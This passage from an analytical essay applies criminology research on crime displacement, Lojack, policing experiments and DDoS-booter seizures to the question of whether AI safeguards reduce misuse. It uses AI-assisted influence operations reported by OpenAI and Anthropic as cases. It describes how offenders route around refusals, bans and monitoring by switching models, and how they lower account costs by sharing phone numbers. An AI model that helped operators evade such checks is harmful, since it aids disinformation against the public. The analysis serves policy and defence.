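The evidence behind some of these rows is slight. CREST found spatial displacement in 28 studies, but target and perpetrator displacement in only one study each. Whether the last row counts as displacement is also disputed. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* lists only five forms and calls the sixth "offender replacement", because it defines displacement as a change that offenders make in order to continue. The distinction makes little difference to whether abuse has fallen,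 since the client gets the comments either way.

The columns correspond only loosely, because a chatbot is neither a place nor a target. Someone who takes a refused request to a rival service is roughly like a burglar who tries the next street, while someone who downloads a model and learns to run it has changed method. The distinction matters when judging how likely each is, because moving to a rival service is much easier.

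Criminologists call displacement benign when the new crime does less harm than the crime it replaces. A robber may turn to petty theft, a drug market may move from a residential street to a remote area, or an offender who used to commit 100 crimes in one place may commit 50 in another. Displacement is malign when it increases harm, for instance by shifting crime to more serious offences or more vulnerable victims. The involvement of port staff in Rotterdam was arguably malign, because employees with access cards can get past security that would stop an outsider.

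If the comment team goes back to writing by hand and produces 500 comments instead of 10,000, the displacement is benign. If it moves from a hosted model to one it runs itself, the same 10,000 comments may appear, but the provider can no longer see the operation or warn the platforms where the comments are posted. That would be a worse outcome than before, even with the same volume of abuse.

### How a measure can protect more than it covers

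A crime prevention measure sometimes reduces crime in places, at times or against targets that it does not cover. In 1994, Clarke and Weisburd named this effect "diffusion of benefits" and proposed two explanations for it, deterrence and discouragement. Evaluators were already reporting the effect as a "halo", a "free bonus" or a "multiplier effect".

Deterrence in this sense happens when offenders overestimate how far a measure reaches. A clear example is a fleet of 80 double-decker buses in the north of England. The operator fitted working cameras to two buses and dummy cameras to three more, and vandalism dropped sharply across the fleet. Staff had taken one of the camera buses round local schools, and several young vandals had been caught, with some publicity. The children knew that cameras could identify them but apparently didn't know how few buses had one.

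Thefts and vandalism in the University of Surrey's car parks similarly fell from 138 incidents in the year before a camera was installed to 65 in the year after. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that the fall was just as large in the one car park the camera didn't cover. In parts of New Jersey, annoying phone calls fell by about 20% after the introduction of Caller-ID, a device that displays the caller's number, although only 1 to 2% of customers had one. Callers usually couldn't tell which customers did.

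Discouragement works when offenders come to believe that the reward from a type of crime no longer justifies the effort, even though they are no more likely to get caught. On one British housing estate, burglars had been targeting the cash in coin-fed gas and electricity meters. The authorities replaced the meters only in homes that had already been burgled, but burglary fell throughout the estate because burglars could no longer count on finding a coin meter in a house picked at random. When London post offices put up screens to prevent robberies over the counter, robberies of staff and customers on the unprotected side fell too.

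These explanations are plausible, but they were proposed after the results were known. Clarke and Weisburd concede that researchers had only come across diffusion by accident and had never set out to measure it. On the London Underground, thefts and robberies fell at stations with new cameras and also at nearby stations without them. The evaluators thought the second fall was a coincidence, while Clarke and Weisburd think it may have been diffusion. The crime figures alone aren't enough to tell which is right. If the cameras' benefits did spread, an evaluator who uses the nearby stations as a comparison group will wrongly conclude that the cameras do nothing.

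Deterrence of this kind can also wear off as offenders discover the real risk, as happened in some crackdowns on drunk driving. Clarke and Weisburd cite Lawrence Sherman's review of 18 police crackdowns. The deterrent effect outlasted the crackdown in five of the six cases where researchers checked. Researchers found displacement in four of the ten cases where they looked for it, all involving drug markets.

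For AI, deterrence would mean that a ban at one provider makes people more careful with other providers, because they don't know how closely each one monitors use. Discouragement would mean that people give up on language models altogether after a few failures, as Musser thought propagandists might. Because they depend on offenders being poorly informed, both effects should be weakest among people who compare tools for a living.

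### Hidden and visible protection

The United States and Mexico introduced Lojack, a radio transmitter for recovering stolen cars, in different ways, which allows an unusually good comparison. An installer hides the device in the car. If the owner reports a theft, the company switches the transmitter on remotely and trackers follow the signal.

In the United States, thieves could not tell which cars had Lojack, a hidden device for tracking stolen vehicles. Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt, in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, argue that a visible precaution such as a deadbolt may send the burglar next door, whereas a hidden one makes every possible target riskier for the criminal. They found that car theft fell sharply in central cities where Lojack was available. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* gives declines of 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark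 and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach since Lojack's introduction, though other causes may have contributed to these raw figures. Ayres and Levitt saw no appreciable change in other kinds of crime. Buyers received less than a tenth of the device's total benefit to society.

Very few cars needed to carry Lojack for it to threaten workshops that strip stolen cars for parts. Suppose 3% of cars have a transmitter and a workshop handles 50 stolen cars a year, chosen without regard to Lojack. The chance that at least one has a transmitter is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or 78%. With 100 cars it is 95%. A single signal can lead the police to the whole workshop, so the device threatens high-volume thieves far more than someone who steals one car for a joyride.

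In Mexico, Ford bought exclusive rights to the Lojack tracking device and installed it free of charge in certain new models in four states. Its dealers advertised this in the local media, so it was widely known which cars had the device. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) used insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004 to compare each model's theft risk before and after the programme began. For the protected cars, the risk fell by 48%, or 119 fewer thefts a year. Thefts of the same models rose by 22 a year in states without the programme, so 18% of the reduction was displaced. There was no clear evidence that thieves shifted to other models, probably because they were supplying a market for particular parts.

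Even visible protection left a net reduction of about 97 thefts a year. The comparison is imperfect because the two countries have different car thieves and police forces, and the Mexican estimate covers only insured cars and uses earlier trends instead of a separate control group. But the direction of the spillovers is what one would expect if thieves avoid cars they know are protected.

AI safeguards can also be visible or hidden. A refusal is visible to anyone who types the request, and an offender can check several chatbots in a few minutes and use the most permissive one. Monitoring is closer to a hidden transmitter, since users don't know which patterns a provider looks for or how often it finds them. As with the car workshops, the risk of detection grows with volume. This uncertainty applies only to hosted models. An offender who runs an open-weight model on a private computer knows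 that its developer is not watching, just as Mexican thieves knew which states had no Lojack.

### What the reviews found

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed more than 200 evaluations of situational crime prevention, of which 102 could be checked in some way for displacement or diffusion. These yielded 574 observations, since one evaluation could cover several forms of displacement or several areas. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations and diffusion in 27%. Thirteen of the studies reported enough data to compare changes in crime in the protected and surrounding areas. In these, when crime did move nearby, the increase there was on average smaller than the reduction in the protected area, so the measures still produced a net benefit.

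The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's guide breaks 572 of the observations down by type.

| Form | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Tactical | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Temporal | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |

Diffusion is about as common as displacement in the total only because of the spatial observations. In every other row, displacement is more common. Together, the 300 non-spatial observations show displacement in 28% of cases and diffusion in 17%. In these data, the usual summary that diffusion is at least as likely as displacement therefore holds only for spatial effects, not for changes of method, target, time or offence. Even for those changes, most observations show no displacement.

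These percentages are rough. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers coded each observation for whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, which does not show that a measure caused either. Many of the evaluations had weak designs, and a few reported an effect without giving data. Evaluators may also have been more likely to look for a change of method or target where they suspected one, which would raise the rates in the rows with fewer observations.

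The CREST review, which covers peer-reviewed studies in English up to March 2021, has much higher figures. Of 69 studies that tried to measure displacement, 38 found some (55%). Of 33 that tried to measure diffusion, 30 found it (91%). CREST counts studies, whereas Guerette and Bowers count observations, so the higher figures do not necessarily mean that displacement has become more common since 2009. A study that makes six observations and finds displacement in one is a positive result in CREST but one in six in Guerette and Bowers. This difference in counting can have a large effect. Guerette and Bowers' 102 evaluations average between five and six observations each, and if every observation had an independent 26% chance of showing displacement, about four in five evaluations would show it at least once. The true share would be lower because observations within a study are not really independent.

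The two reviews also covered different material. Guerette and Bowers excluded targeted police tactics but included government reports and books. CREST included any intervention meant to deter crime. Half of the studies in which it found spatial displacement involved surveillance schemes, mainly police patrols.

CREST concludes from its percentages that diffusion is more likely than displacement. That is doubtful, because only about half as many studies looked for diffusion as for displacement, and those that did may have been the ones with a promising pattern to report. More studies found displacement (38) than diffusion (30).

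Earlier reviews came to similarly cautious conclusions. In 1993, John Eck reviewed 33 studies and found little or no displacement in 30 of them. A year later, René Hesseling reviewed 55 studies and found no displacement in 40% of them and at least some in the other 60%.

Research on policing uses stronger designs. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies of extra police attention to small high-crime places, 27 of them randomised. In these studies, 62 of 78 tests found noteworthy reductions in crime, and nearby areas were more likely to benefit than to suffer. *Problem-oriented policing for reducing crime and disorder* (Hinkle, Weisburd and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 34 studies in which police analysed a specific problem and designed a response to it. Crime and disorder fell by 34% relative to comparison groups,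 with no significant displacement. The effect was smaller in randomised experiments and after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successes.

### The Bogotá experiment

Nearly all of this research concerns small interventions and measures displacement only a short distance away. In 2016 the city of Bogotá agreed to a much larger intervention. Working with the police, Blattman and colleagues selected 1,919 street segments (stretches between two junctions) with crime problems. For eight months the city increased patrol time on 756 of them, chosen at random, from 92 minutes a day to 169. It also assigned 201 segments to better lighting, clean-up and other services, with some segments receiving both. The city hired no extra officers, but each patrol area had about 130 segments, so the other streets lost little police time. The researchers tracked reported crime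 on a further 77,848 segments within 250 metres of the experimental ones.

On the treated streets, the main estimate was a reduction of only about 100 crimes over the eight months. Across the city, the best estimate was an increase of about 800 crimes, or 2%. Both results could have been due to chance, so the experiment does not show that the policy raised crime, but it does make a large citywide benefit unlikely. The 2019 working paper rules out a total reduction of more than 2 to 3%, and the journal version by Blattman and colleagues (2021) rules out one of more than 2%.

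Most studies would miss an effect of this kind. If treated streets had 100 fewer crimes and the city as a whole had 800 more, about 900 extra crimes occurred elsewhere, or roughly one for every 85 nearby street segments. The median study of hot spots policing had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group, and some studies looked for displacement only within a block or two or only after the extra patrols had ended. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025), a study of police crackdowns in the Brazilian city of Fortaleza, makes the same criticism of earlier work.

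The results also differed by type of crime. When direct effects and spillovers are combined, reported property crimes rose by 990 and violent crimes fell by 177, including 60 fewer homicides and sexual assaults. Neither change was statistically significant, but the difference between them was. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief who meets a patrol still wants the money and goes elsewhere, whereas a violent quarrel that a patrol interrupts may never resume. If so, the premise that offenders' motivation stays unchanged is fairly accurate for calculated crime but inaccurate for crimes of passion.

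*Outcome Modeling in Design-Based Inference for Spatial Settings* (2026) describes a similar trial in Medellín, Colombia, in 2015. For six months, police increased daily patrol time at each of 384 hot spots, out of 967, from about an hour to at least 105 minutes. Blattman and colleagues report that the direct effects were again small. They found no evidence that nearby streets benefited, and the margin of error was wide enough to include harm.

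The Bogotá experiment does not refute the reviews. The additional patrols hardly reduced crime even on the streets that received them, so the experiment provides little evidence about measures with a strong direct effect, such as Lojack in Mexico. Braga and colleagues cite it as one of several recent results that ran against the general pattern, and their average still favours diffusion. But the experiment is a good reason to distrust the claim that benefits usually spread, because studies that measure crime only as far as the next block miss changes in crime farther away.

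### From streets to AI models

The best-supported findings in this literature are the least applicable to AI misuse. Almost half of the observations in Guerette and Bowers concern movement to other places, and only 9% concern changes of method. For AI misuse, the pressing question is whether people who are refused or banned will switch to a different tool, which is usually a change of method. The direct evidence on changes of method consists of 49 observations, 11 of which suggested displacement.

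Much of what discourages burglars from moving to a new area is distance, since they would have to travel, learn the exits of an unfamiliar street and perhaps deal with other offenders who regard it as theirs. Someone banned from a chatbot can open another in a browser tab, and nobody defends it as territory. Familiarity is a better guide than distance to where people go online, because they still keep to the services they know. A banned user would probably try a similar chatbot first and move to an unfamiliar kind of tool later, if at all.

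Counting the offenders who give up can also mislead when a minority of offenders cause most of the harm. Suppose 57 out of 100 would-be commenters stop at the first refusal, matching the share of Bennett and Wright's burglars who did not say they would look elsewhere. If those 57 wanted ten comments each and the other 43 are organised teams that want 10,000 each, the teams still account for more than 99.8% of the planned comments. Harm is less concentrated in burglary because a burglar can enter only one house at a time.

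Displacement may also be impossible to detect. The criminologist Ken Pease, whom Clarke and Weisburd quote, pointed out that if some burglars turned to robbery, others to cheque fraud and others to drug dealing, even total displacement would be indistinguishable from the normal variation in crime rates. An AI provider sees less than the police, who at least record several types of crime across a whole city. If a banned team divides its work among two other chatbots, a downloaded model and a freelance writer, the provider that banned it sees only that the requests have stopped.

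## What happened when online abuse was made more expensive

In a DDoS (distributed denial-of-service) attack, someone floods a website or a home connection with traffic until it stops working. Police and companies have tried for about a decade to disrupt the sites that sell these attacks. Researchers can count many of the attacks whichever service launched them, so they can see more of what offenders do next than an AI provider can. This makes the disruptions a good test of whether displacement is worse online, where switching to another seller may take one click.

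### How researchers count attacks

Booters are sites that sell DDoS attacks. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) describes subscriptions that start at a few dollars a month and cost about $20 for unlimited use. A typical attack lasts five to ten minutes and is too weak to take down a major site, but it can disconnect a rival from an online game or interrupt a school's online exam. Most customers have little technical skill, and many wrongly believe that using a booter is legal.

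Many booters send small requests to badly configured servers, called reflectors, which then send much more data to the victim. Researchers measure these attacks by running decoy reflectors that log each request without forwarding any traffic. The logs identify the victim but not the customer or the booter. About three-quarters of booters also publish running totals of their attacks as advertising. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) checked these totals for signs that they were made up. It found that the busiest booters' figures varied as real counts do, and dropped in the same weeks as the number of attacks the decoys recorded.

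### The seizures of December 2018

On 19 December 2018, the FBI seized the web domains of 15 booters. Collier and colleagues estimate that attacks were 32% below the expected level over the next ten weeks, with a 95% range of 27% to 37%.

The seizures affected every country at once, so there was no untouched group to compare with. The researchers therefore used an interrupted time-series design, which compares a series with its own earlier course. Their model of *A*, the expected number of attacks in a week, is

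log *A* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *s* + *d* × *I*

where *a* is a constant, *t* is the week, *b* is the rate of growth and *s* adjusts for the time of year, because attacks follow the school holidays. *I* equals 1 in the weeks when the intervention is supposed to be working and 0 in all others, so *d* captures how far attacks departed from their usual course in those weeks. For the 2018 seizures *d* was −0.393. Since e^−0.393 is 0.675, attacks were at about 68% of the level that the trend and the season predicted.

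This design can't separate the effect of the seizures from that of anything else that happened in the same weeks. Collier and colleagues also chose the weeks *I* covers after seeing where attacks had dropped, which tends to make effects look clearer than they were. Differences between countries give some reassurance. Attacks on American targets fell by 49%, while those on French targets hardly changed, possibly because French customers have booters in their own language. A worldwide cause unrelated to the seizures should have reduced attacks on French targets too.

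Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, studied the same seizures using traffic records from two internet providers and a major exchange point, and found weaker evidence that they worked. Requests to reflectors fell sharply, but the attack traffic that reached victims and the number of systems under attack did not fall significantly. Collier and colleagues suspect that these records, which ended in January 2019, covered too short a period to adjust for seasonal changes. The most careful count of victims by Kopp and colleagues also covered only large attacks that used one protocol, NTP, whereas Collier and colleagues saw the decline mainly in another, LDAP. Attacks probably did fall for a while, but 32% may be too high for the kinds of attack that hurt victims most.

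Displacement was easy to see. The seizures closed two of the three largest booters, and the third ended up with about 60% of the recovering market. One of the seized booters had kept a spare domain since June. Three days after the seizure, its new site was among the million most visited on the web, and customers' old passwords still worked. Some of the trade also appears to have switched to attacking victims directly from hijacked computers. Decoy reflectors can't detect such attacks, so displacement may account for part of the lasting decline in the attacks they recorded.

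### Two waves of seizures

In December 2022 police tried again on a larger scale, seizing 49 domains belonging to 48 booters. This took down about half of the booters then operating. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) had also set up fake booters that showed a warning to anyone who registered. Vu and colleagues found that self-reported attacks fell from about 55 million a week to 45 million. Three other datasets also showed significant falls in reflected attacks, the kind most typical of booters. Attack counts in all four datasets had recovered within about six weeks.

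The drop from 55 to 45 million attacks a week is 18%, but some of it was seasonal. In the time-series model, attacks were 13% lower than expected (coefficient −0.138), with a 95% range of about 5% to 20%. Two of the four datasets had also shown significant falls at Christmas 2021, when there were no seizures, so Vu and colleagues regard the measured effect as an upper bound. Even if the fall had stayed at 10 million a week for all six weeks, the seizures would have prevented 60 million attacks, or about 2% of a year's total at the earlier rate.

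Of the 48 booters, 23 never came back. The other 25 reopened under new domains, half of them within 19 hours, but the new sites drew 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones. The number of attacks recovered anyway, largely because small new booters opened. The two biggest booters, which accounted for more than half of self-reported attacks, survived both waves. Unlike in 2018, they did not absorb the closed sites' customers, and they grew no faster than before.

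Police redirected the seized domains to a warning page hosted by the researchers, who could then follow visitors from one seized site to the next. Of about 653,000 internet addresses, 75% visited only one seized site and fewer than 1% visited more than ten. Most customers apparently did not try several alternatives, even though doing so would have taken a few clicks. However, the page did not record visits to booters that were still running, so the share who looked elsewhere is probably higher. A leading directory of booters had also closed after the first wave, which made replacements harder to find.

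The second wave of seizures, in May 2023, took 13 domains from 11 booters, nine of which had already lost domains the previous December. All 11 reopened, half of them within 42 hours, and no dataset shows a significant fall in attacks.

One possible reason is that operators and customers who would give up easily had already left. Visits to the reopened sites dropped by 70% after the second wave but recovered within two weeks, which suggests that the remaining customers were fewer and more committed. Operators may also have learned from the first wave. Once they had registered a new domain, they typically needed two hours to reopen, down from eight, and fewer of them used American companies that the FBI could reach easily. But the total time offline rose from 19 hours to 42, so the evidence that they were better prepared is mixed.

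The second wave of seizures was also much smaller and did not coincide with Christmas, so it would probably have had less effect even if nobody had learned anything from the first. It is therefore weak evidence that repetition itself makes seizures less effective, but it does show that a small wave of seizures against the survivors of an earlier one can achieve almost nothing.

Police have continued to act against booters. Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF* quotes Europol's announcement that 21 countries took down 53 domains in April 2026 and sent more than 75,000 warnings to customers. *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the US Justice Department seized a booter that had already lost a domain in 2022 and that security experts credited with more than 550,000 users. The department has seized over 100 such domains in eight years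 and charged 12 people. The market has survived, though nobody knows how large it would have become without this pressure. Vu and colleagues found that the belief that booters are legal had become much less common on one large hacking forum over five years.

### A price on fake accounts

Phone verification works more like a permanent tax on fake accounts than a raid. Vendors with large banks of SIM cards sell the verification codes needed to open these accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) describes the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the codes' daily prices in 197 countries. The University of Cambridge gives the following average prices for the year to July 2025.

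| Country | Average price across platforms | Platform | Average price across countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X and Instagram | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Shopify | $0.08 |

In the 30 days before national elections, the price rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram. Facebook and Instagram showed no such pattern. The Cambridge researchers think this is because WhatsApp and Telegram show which country a number comes from, so a campaign aimed at one country's voters needs local numbers. On Facebook, few readers will notice that an account posting about an American election was registered in Russia.

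If that is right, strict SIM rules protect a country only on platforms where a foreign number looks out of place. Japan's rules make a fake Japanese WhatsApp account expensive, but a Facebook campaign aimed at Japan can use numbers from a cheaper country. Similarly, when Russia banned registering accounts on behalf of other people, vendors stopped selling verifications with Russian numbers but kept selling those from other countries. Anton Dek, who co-led the research, thinks high prices probably suppress abuse. This is plausible, but the index records prices and stocks, not how many fake accounts a higher price prevents.

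Dek points out that vendors can use one SIM card on hundreds of platforms, so they recover its price on popular apps and sell the rest at a profit. *Identity Amortization* works out how much an offender saves when one number also verifies several accounts on the same platform. Suppose a number costs *K* and verifies *m* accounts, and each account has further costs *c*, such as an email address. If the offender uses every number fully, an account costs

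*K*/*m* + *c*

and not *K* + *c*. The paper applies this to the prices of fake Google accounts in 2013 and 2014. A single-use code cost 14 cents, a SIM card between 14 and 42 cents, and the other costs came to about half a cent. With five accounts per card, an account cost 3.4 to 9 cents, compared with 14.6 cents for one verified by its own code. An estimate that charges every account for a separate number would therefore be 1.6 to 4.3 times too high. With the Cambridge index's recent code prices for the United States and Britain, the range is about 1.2 to 4.3, but the SIM prices and the figure of five accounts are still the old ones.

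The same correction applies to bans on AI accounts. If one $50 phone number can verify five accounts, the 20 accounts needed for the comment campaign cost $200 instead of $1,000.

The effect also depends on which price a platform tries to raise. In the paper's example with 42-cent SIM cards, raising the price of single-use codes by a cent costs an honest user one cent more but doesn't affect the offender, who uses SIM cards instead. A limit of three accounts per number raises the offender's cost for 60 accounts from $5.38 to $8.74, while a person with one account pays nothing extra. A provider may also be able to use a shared number to find and close every account that used it.

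### Limits on forwarding and removal from a platform

Platforms can also add friction after a message has been written, by making it harder to forward. In April 2020 WhatsApp began limiting messages that had already passed through a long chain of forwards, so that users could forward them to only one chat at a time instead of five. Within weeks the company reported a 70% fall in the number of these messages. The obstacle was small, since a determined user could still forward the message to one chat after another, but most people who forward a message probably have no stake in it and will not take the trouble.

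The figure covers true and false messages alike, and it does not measure how many of them people shared in another way or on another app. In 2019, Philipe de Freitas Melo and colleagues simulated WhatsApp's earlier limit of five chats, using data from public groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. They found that the limit could considerably delay the spread of a message but would not stop highly viral content. A delay may still be valuable if it gives fact-checkers time to respond before an election.

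Removal from a platform is much harsher, but its effects do not necessarily last longer. In late 2022 several technology companies tried to force Kiwi Farms, a forum known for organised harassment, offline by withdrawing the services it relied on. Vu and colleagues note that the forum recovered after a few months. In an earlier study of its users, Anh Vu, Alice Hutchings and Ross Anderson found that some activity moved to Telegram and some to the forum's older web addresses, and that users quickly returned once the main site was working again.

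Even so, the forum's activity and traffic ended up at about half their previous level. Roughly 87% of casual users left, compared with half of the core members. The casual users were the equivalent of marginal offenders in AI misuse. It is less clear how much harassment their departure prevented, because a few committed members can do a great deal of it.

### When the effect lasted

Reviews of offline measures usually found that they prevented more crime than they displaced. The booter market also saw a net reduction at first, but it then recovered much more fully. The recovery took weeks, although a market whose customers were well informed and had a substitute one click away should have recovered in days. The recovery time varied with the measure.

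| Measure | Estimated fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
| Police seize 49 domains, December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 weeks at most |
| Police seize 13 domains, May 2023 | None detected | None |

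The first three rows are estimates by Collier and colleagues, and the last two are by Vu and colleagues. They used partly different data, so small differences between the two sets of estimates mean little. Vu and colleagues also say the 2018 recovery took about six weeks, not ten.

Closing the section of Hack Forums where customers compared booters and read their advertisements had the longest-lasting effect in the table. It made every booter harder to find, even though it shut none of them down. Closing Webstresser removed the biggest booter but left customers with plenty of others. Substitutes are evidently worth less to offenders when they are hard to find or awkward to use. When PayPal closed the accounts of vDOS, another large booter, only 11% of the customers who had paid that way switched to Bitcoin. The service probably still remained profitable until the police arrested its operators.

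It also matters how easily booters can replace what police take away. A new domain is cheap and takes minutes to register, so seizing one removes very little that a booter needs. Kopp and colleagues argue that police should also go after the reflectors, which stay online for other attackers to use when a booter closes. In their conference slides, Collier and colleagues recommend targeting the people who manage the servers. These people may be hard to replace, because the work requires moderate technical skill but is tedious and brings little status. A few suppliers may be another weak point, because small booters often resell attacks that larger ones carry out. On the seized sites, ten booters received 97% of the automated requests, many of which probably came from such resellers. However, Webstresser seems to have been such a supplier, and attacks recovered three weeks after its closure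 took effect.

The best evidence on the effect of sustained pressure comes from an advertising campaign. From December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA paid for search advertisements telling people in Britain who looked for booters that DDoS attacks are illegal. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds. While it ran, attacks on British targets stopped growing, whereas attacks on American targets grew faster than before. Attacks on British targets began to rise again within a few months after the campaign ended. Collier and colleagues infer that the advertisements kept newcomers out and affected established customers less. Similar campaigns in other European countries had mixed results, so the British campaign's success may have depended on its timing or audience.

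Like the reflectors, an open-weight model remains available when a site that sells access to it closes, so customers who can run the model themselves lose little. Most booter customers could not have launched an attack on their own, which is probably why closing a website had any effect on them.

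## AI-assisted disinformation: which costs do safeguards raise?

Seizing a booter's domain achieves little when the operator can replace it within hours. Safeguards on AI models face a similar problem with influence operations. They make text and images harder to produce, which hinders an operation only if it is short of them.

A bottleneck is the step in an abuse campaign that limits its scale, so making other steps harder changes little. Suppose the team behind the trade-bill comments can produce 10,000 comments a day with a chatbot, and has 50 fake accounts that each post 20 times a day. It can publish 1,000 comments a day. If refusals and bans halve the number it can write, it still publishes 1,000, but if the platform suspends half the accounts, it publishes 500. The chatbot's safeguards don't reduce what the team publishes until they cut its writing by more than 90%. The figure of 20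 posts comes from instructions OpenAI found for "Trolling Stone", a 2025 campaign in support of an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina.

Making a step more expensive can matter even if that step doesn't limit volume, as long as it takes up much of the budget, but text may be only a small share. If text is a tenth of the budget, the 7% that monitoring could add to its cost in the example based on Musser's model would raise the total by 0.7%.

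### What AI makes cheaper at each step

| Step | What AI makes cheaper | What can make it dearer again | Who controls that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Strategy papers, target lists, staff manuals | Refusals, monitoring, bans | AI provider |
| Writing | Posts, articles and translations in bulk | Refusals, usage caps, bans | AI provider |
| Images and video | Cartoons, memes, artificial newsreaders | Refusals, removal of fakes | AI provider and platform |
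| Accounts | Biographies, profile photos, software to run many accounts | Phone checks, suspension of linked accounts | Platform |
| Distribution | Advertising copy, articles to offer to editors | Checks on advertisers and authors | Platforms and news outlets |
| Reaching real people | Replies and one-to-one conversation | Lower ranking, limits on forwarding | Platform |

Influence operations use AI for planning and administrative work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its model Claude. The material they produced included doctrine manuals, target databases and employment contracts. A Russian-speaking operator who supplied a radio station in the Central African Republic used Claude to decide which employees to keep.

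AI's savings are most obvious in writing. Anthropic traced one network to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 invented news sites, sometimes rewriting the same story with opposite political slants for different readers.

One provider's safeguards often cover only part of a disinformation campaign, because the images come from a different provider. Claude doesn't generate images, so an operator in Bangladesh who had it write 1,500 image prompts probably took them to another company's model.

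AI can invent a face and a life story for a fake account but can't stop the platform from suspending it. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a team that probably worked at a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. One of the team's internal reports analysed Facebook at length, including how to keep accounts active and have replacements ready. OpenAI doesn't mention the team worrying similarly about getting enough text. New accounts are cheap, as the Cambridge price index shows, but they have no followers, and convincing followers are much harder to buy.

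### More text than readers

One batch of tweets comes close to a natural experiment. An operator linked to the Russian network Rybar generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most successful, posted by an account with more than 600,000 followers, got over 150,000 views. The least successful, posted by an account with 827 followers, got 57. Both tweets took the same effort to write, and the roughly 700-fold difference in followers accounts for most of the roughly 2,600-fold difference in views. Six tweets are a tiny sample and their wording differed, but outsiders rarely get to compare posts this similar.

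Other campaigns also had plenty of text and few readers. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement recorded that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them, or 0.3%, got more than 300 shares or comments.

The LKM network's thousands of articles also drew little visible engagement. Anthropic attributes this partly to having disrupted the network early. But most of the network's fake accounts dated from June and July 2025, and Anthropic's report covers disruptions from December 2025 onwards, so the network had at least four months to find readers. Among Anthropic's nine cases, content reached the most people through state media that already had radio and television audiences.

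Both companies grade operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, now an investigator at OpenAI, devised for the Brookings Institution. Category 1 content stays in one community on one platform. In Category 4 it reaches mainstream media, in Category 5 prominent people amplify it, and in Category 6 it provokes a policy response or other concrete action. Of Anthropic's nine cases, one was in Category 1, three in Category 2, three in Category 3 and one in Category 4. Anthropic gave no category for the remaining case, in which four people used Claude to prepare material for Russian state media.

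The scale measures where content spreads, not how many people read or believe it. "Trolling Stone" reached Category 4 because regional Argentine news sites published some of its articles, although its typical Facebook posts drew single-digit engagement. The Rybar operation was only in Category 3 despite its 150,000 views.

The operation with the highest rating so far apparently used little AI for its published content. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, calls it "Dark Clark". Its Russian operators appear to have controlled a supposed research centre in Latin America through an invented woman named Mia Clark. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that Dark Clark was the first Category 5 operation OpenAI had disrupted, and that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write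 internal reports to a superior. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), local employees, who apparently didn't know whom they worked for, wrote much of what the centre published. The operators also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents.

AI text may help more when a campaign publishes through outlets that already have readers. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes an Iranian operation, from the same OpenAI report, that used seven fake Western journalists and nearly 100 articles. Another operation, probably Russian, placed articles on African news sites under the name of a Dr Manuel Godsin, who does not seem to exist. Fluent writing helps because an editor has to find such articles good enough to print. However, a few dozen articles also take little work to write by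 hand, and an editor who checks the author's identity will stop them whether a person or an AI wrote them.

### What operators did after a refusal or a ban

OpenAI first exposed "Stop News", a Russian operation that looks like the work of a marketing company, in October 2024. A year later, OpenAI reported that the operation had returned and that OpenAI had banned it again. The operators used ChatGPT to write French articles praising Russia's role in Africa and English articles criticising Ukraine, for the same fake news outlets as before. They had switched tools for part of the work, making far fewer images with ChatGPT but using it to write scripts and prompts for videos that they apparently generated with other companies' models. OpenAI does not explain how it recognised the returning accounts.

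VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, also noticed that the operation used far fewer AI images after Meta and OpenAI had exposed it. Exposure may have discouraged the use of images, but the move to video suggests that the operation redirected some of its effort. Neither version attracted a large audience. The main X account had 172 followers in August 2025, and although the 50 videos on one YouTube channel averaged 5,100 views, OpenAI saw no sign that anyone shared them. OpenAI also downgraded the original operation from Category 3 to Category 2 because later research showed that its "partnerships" with British websites were probably fictional.

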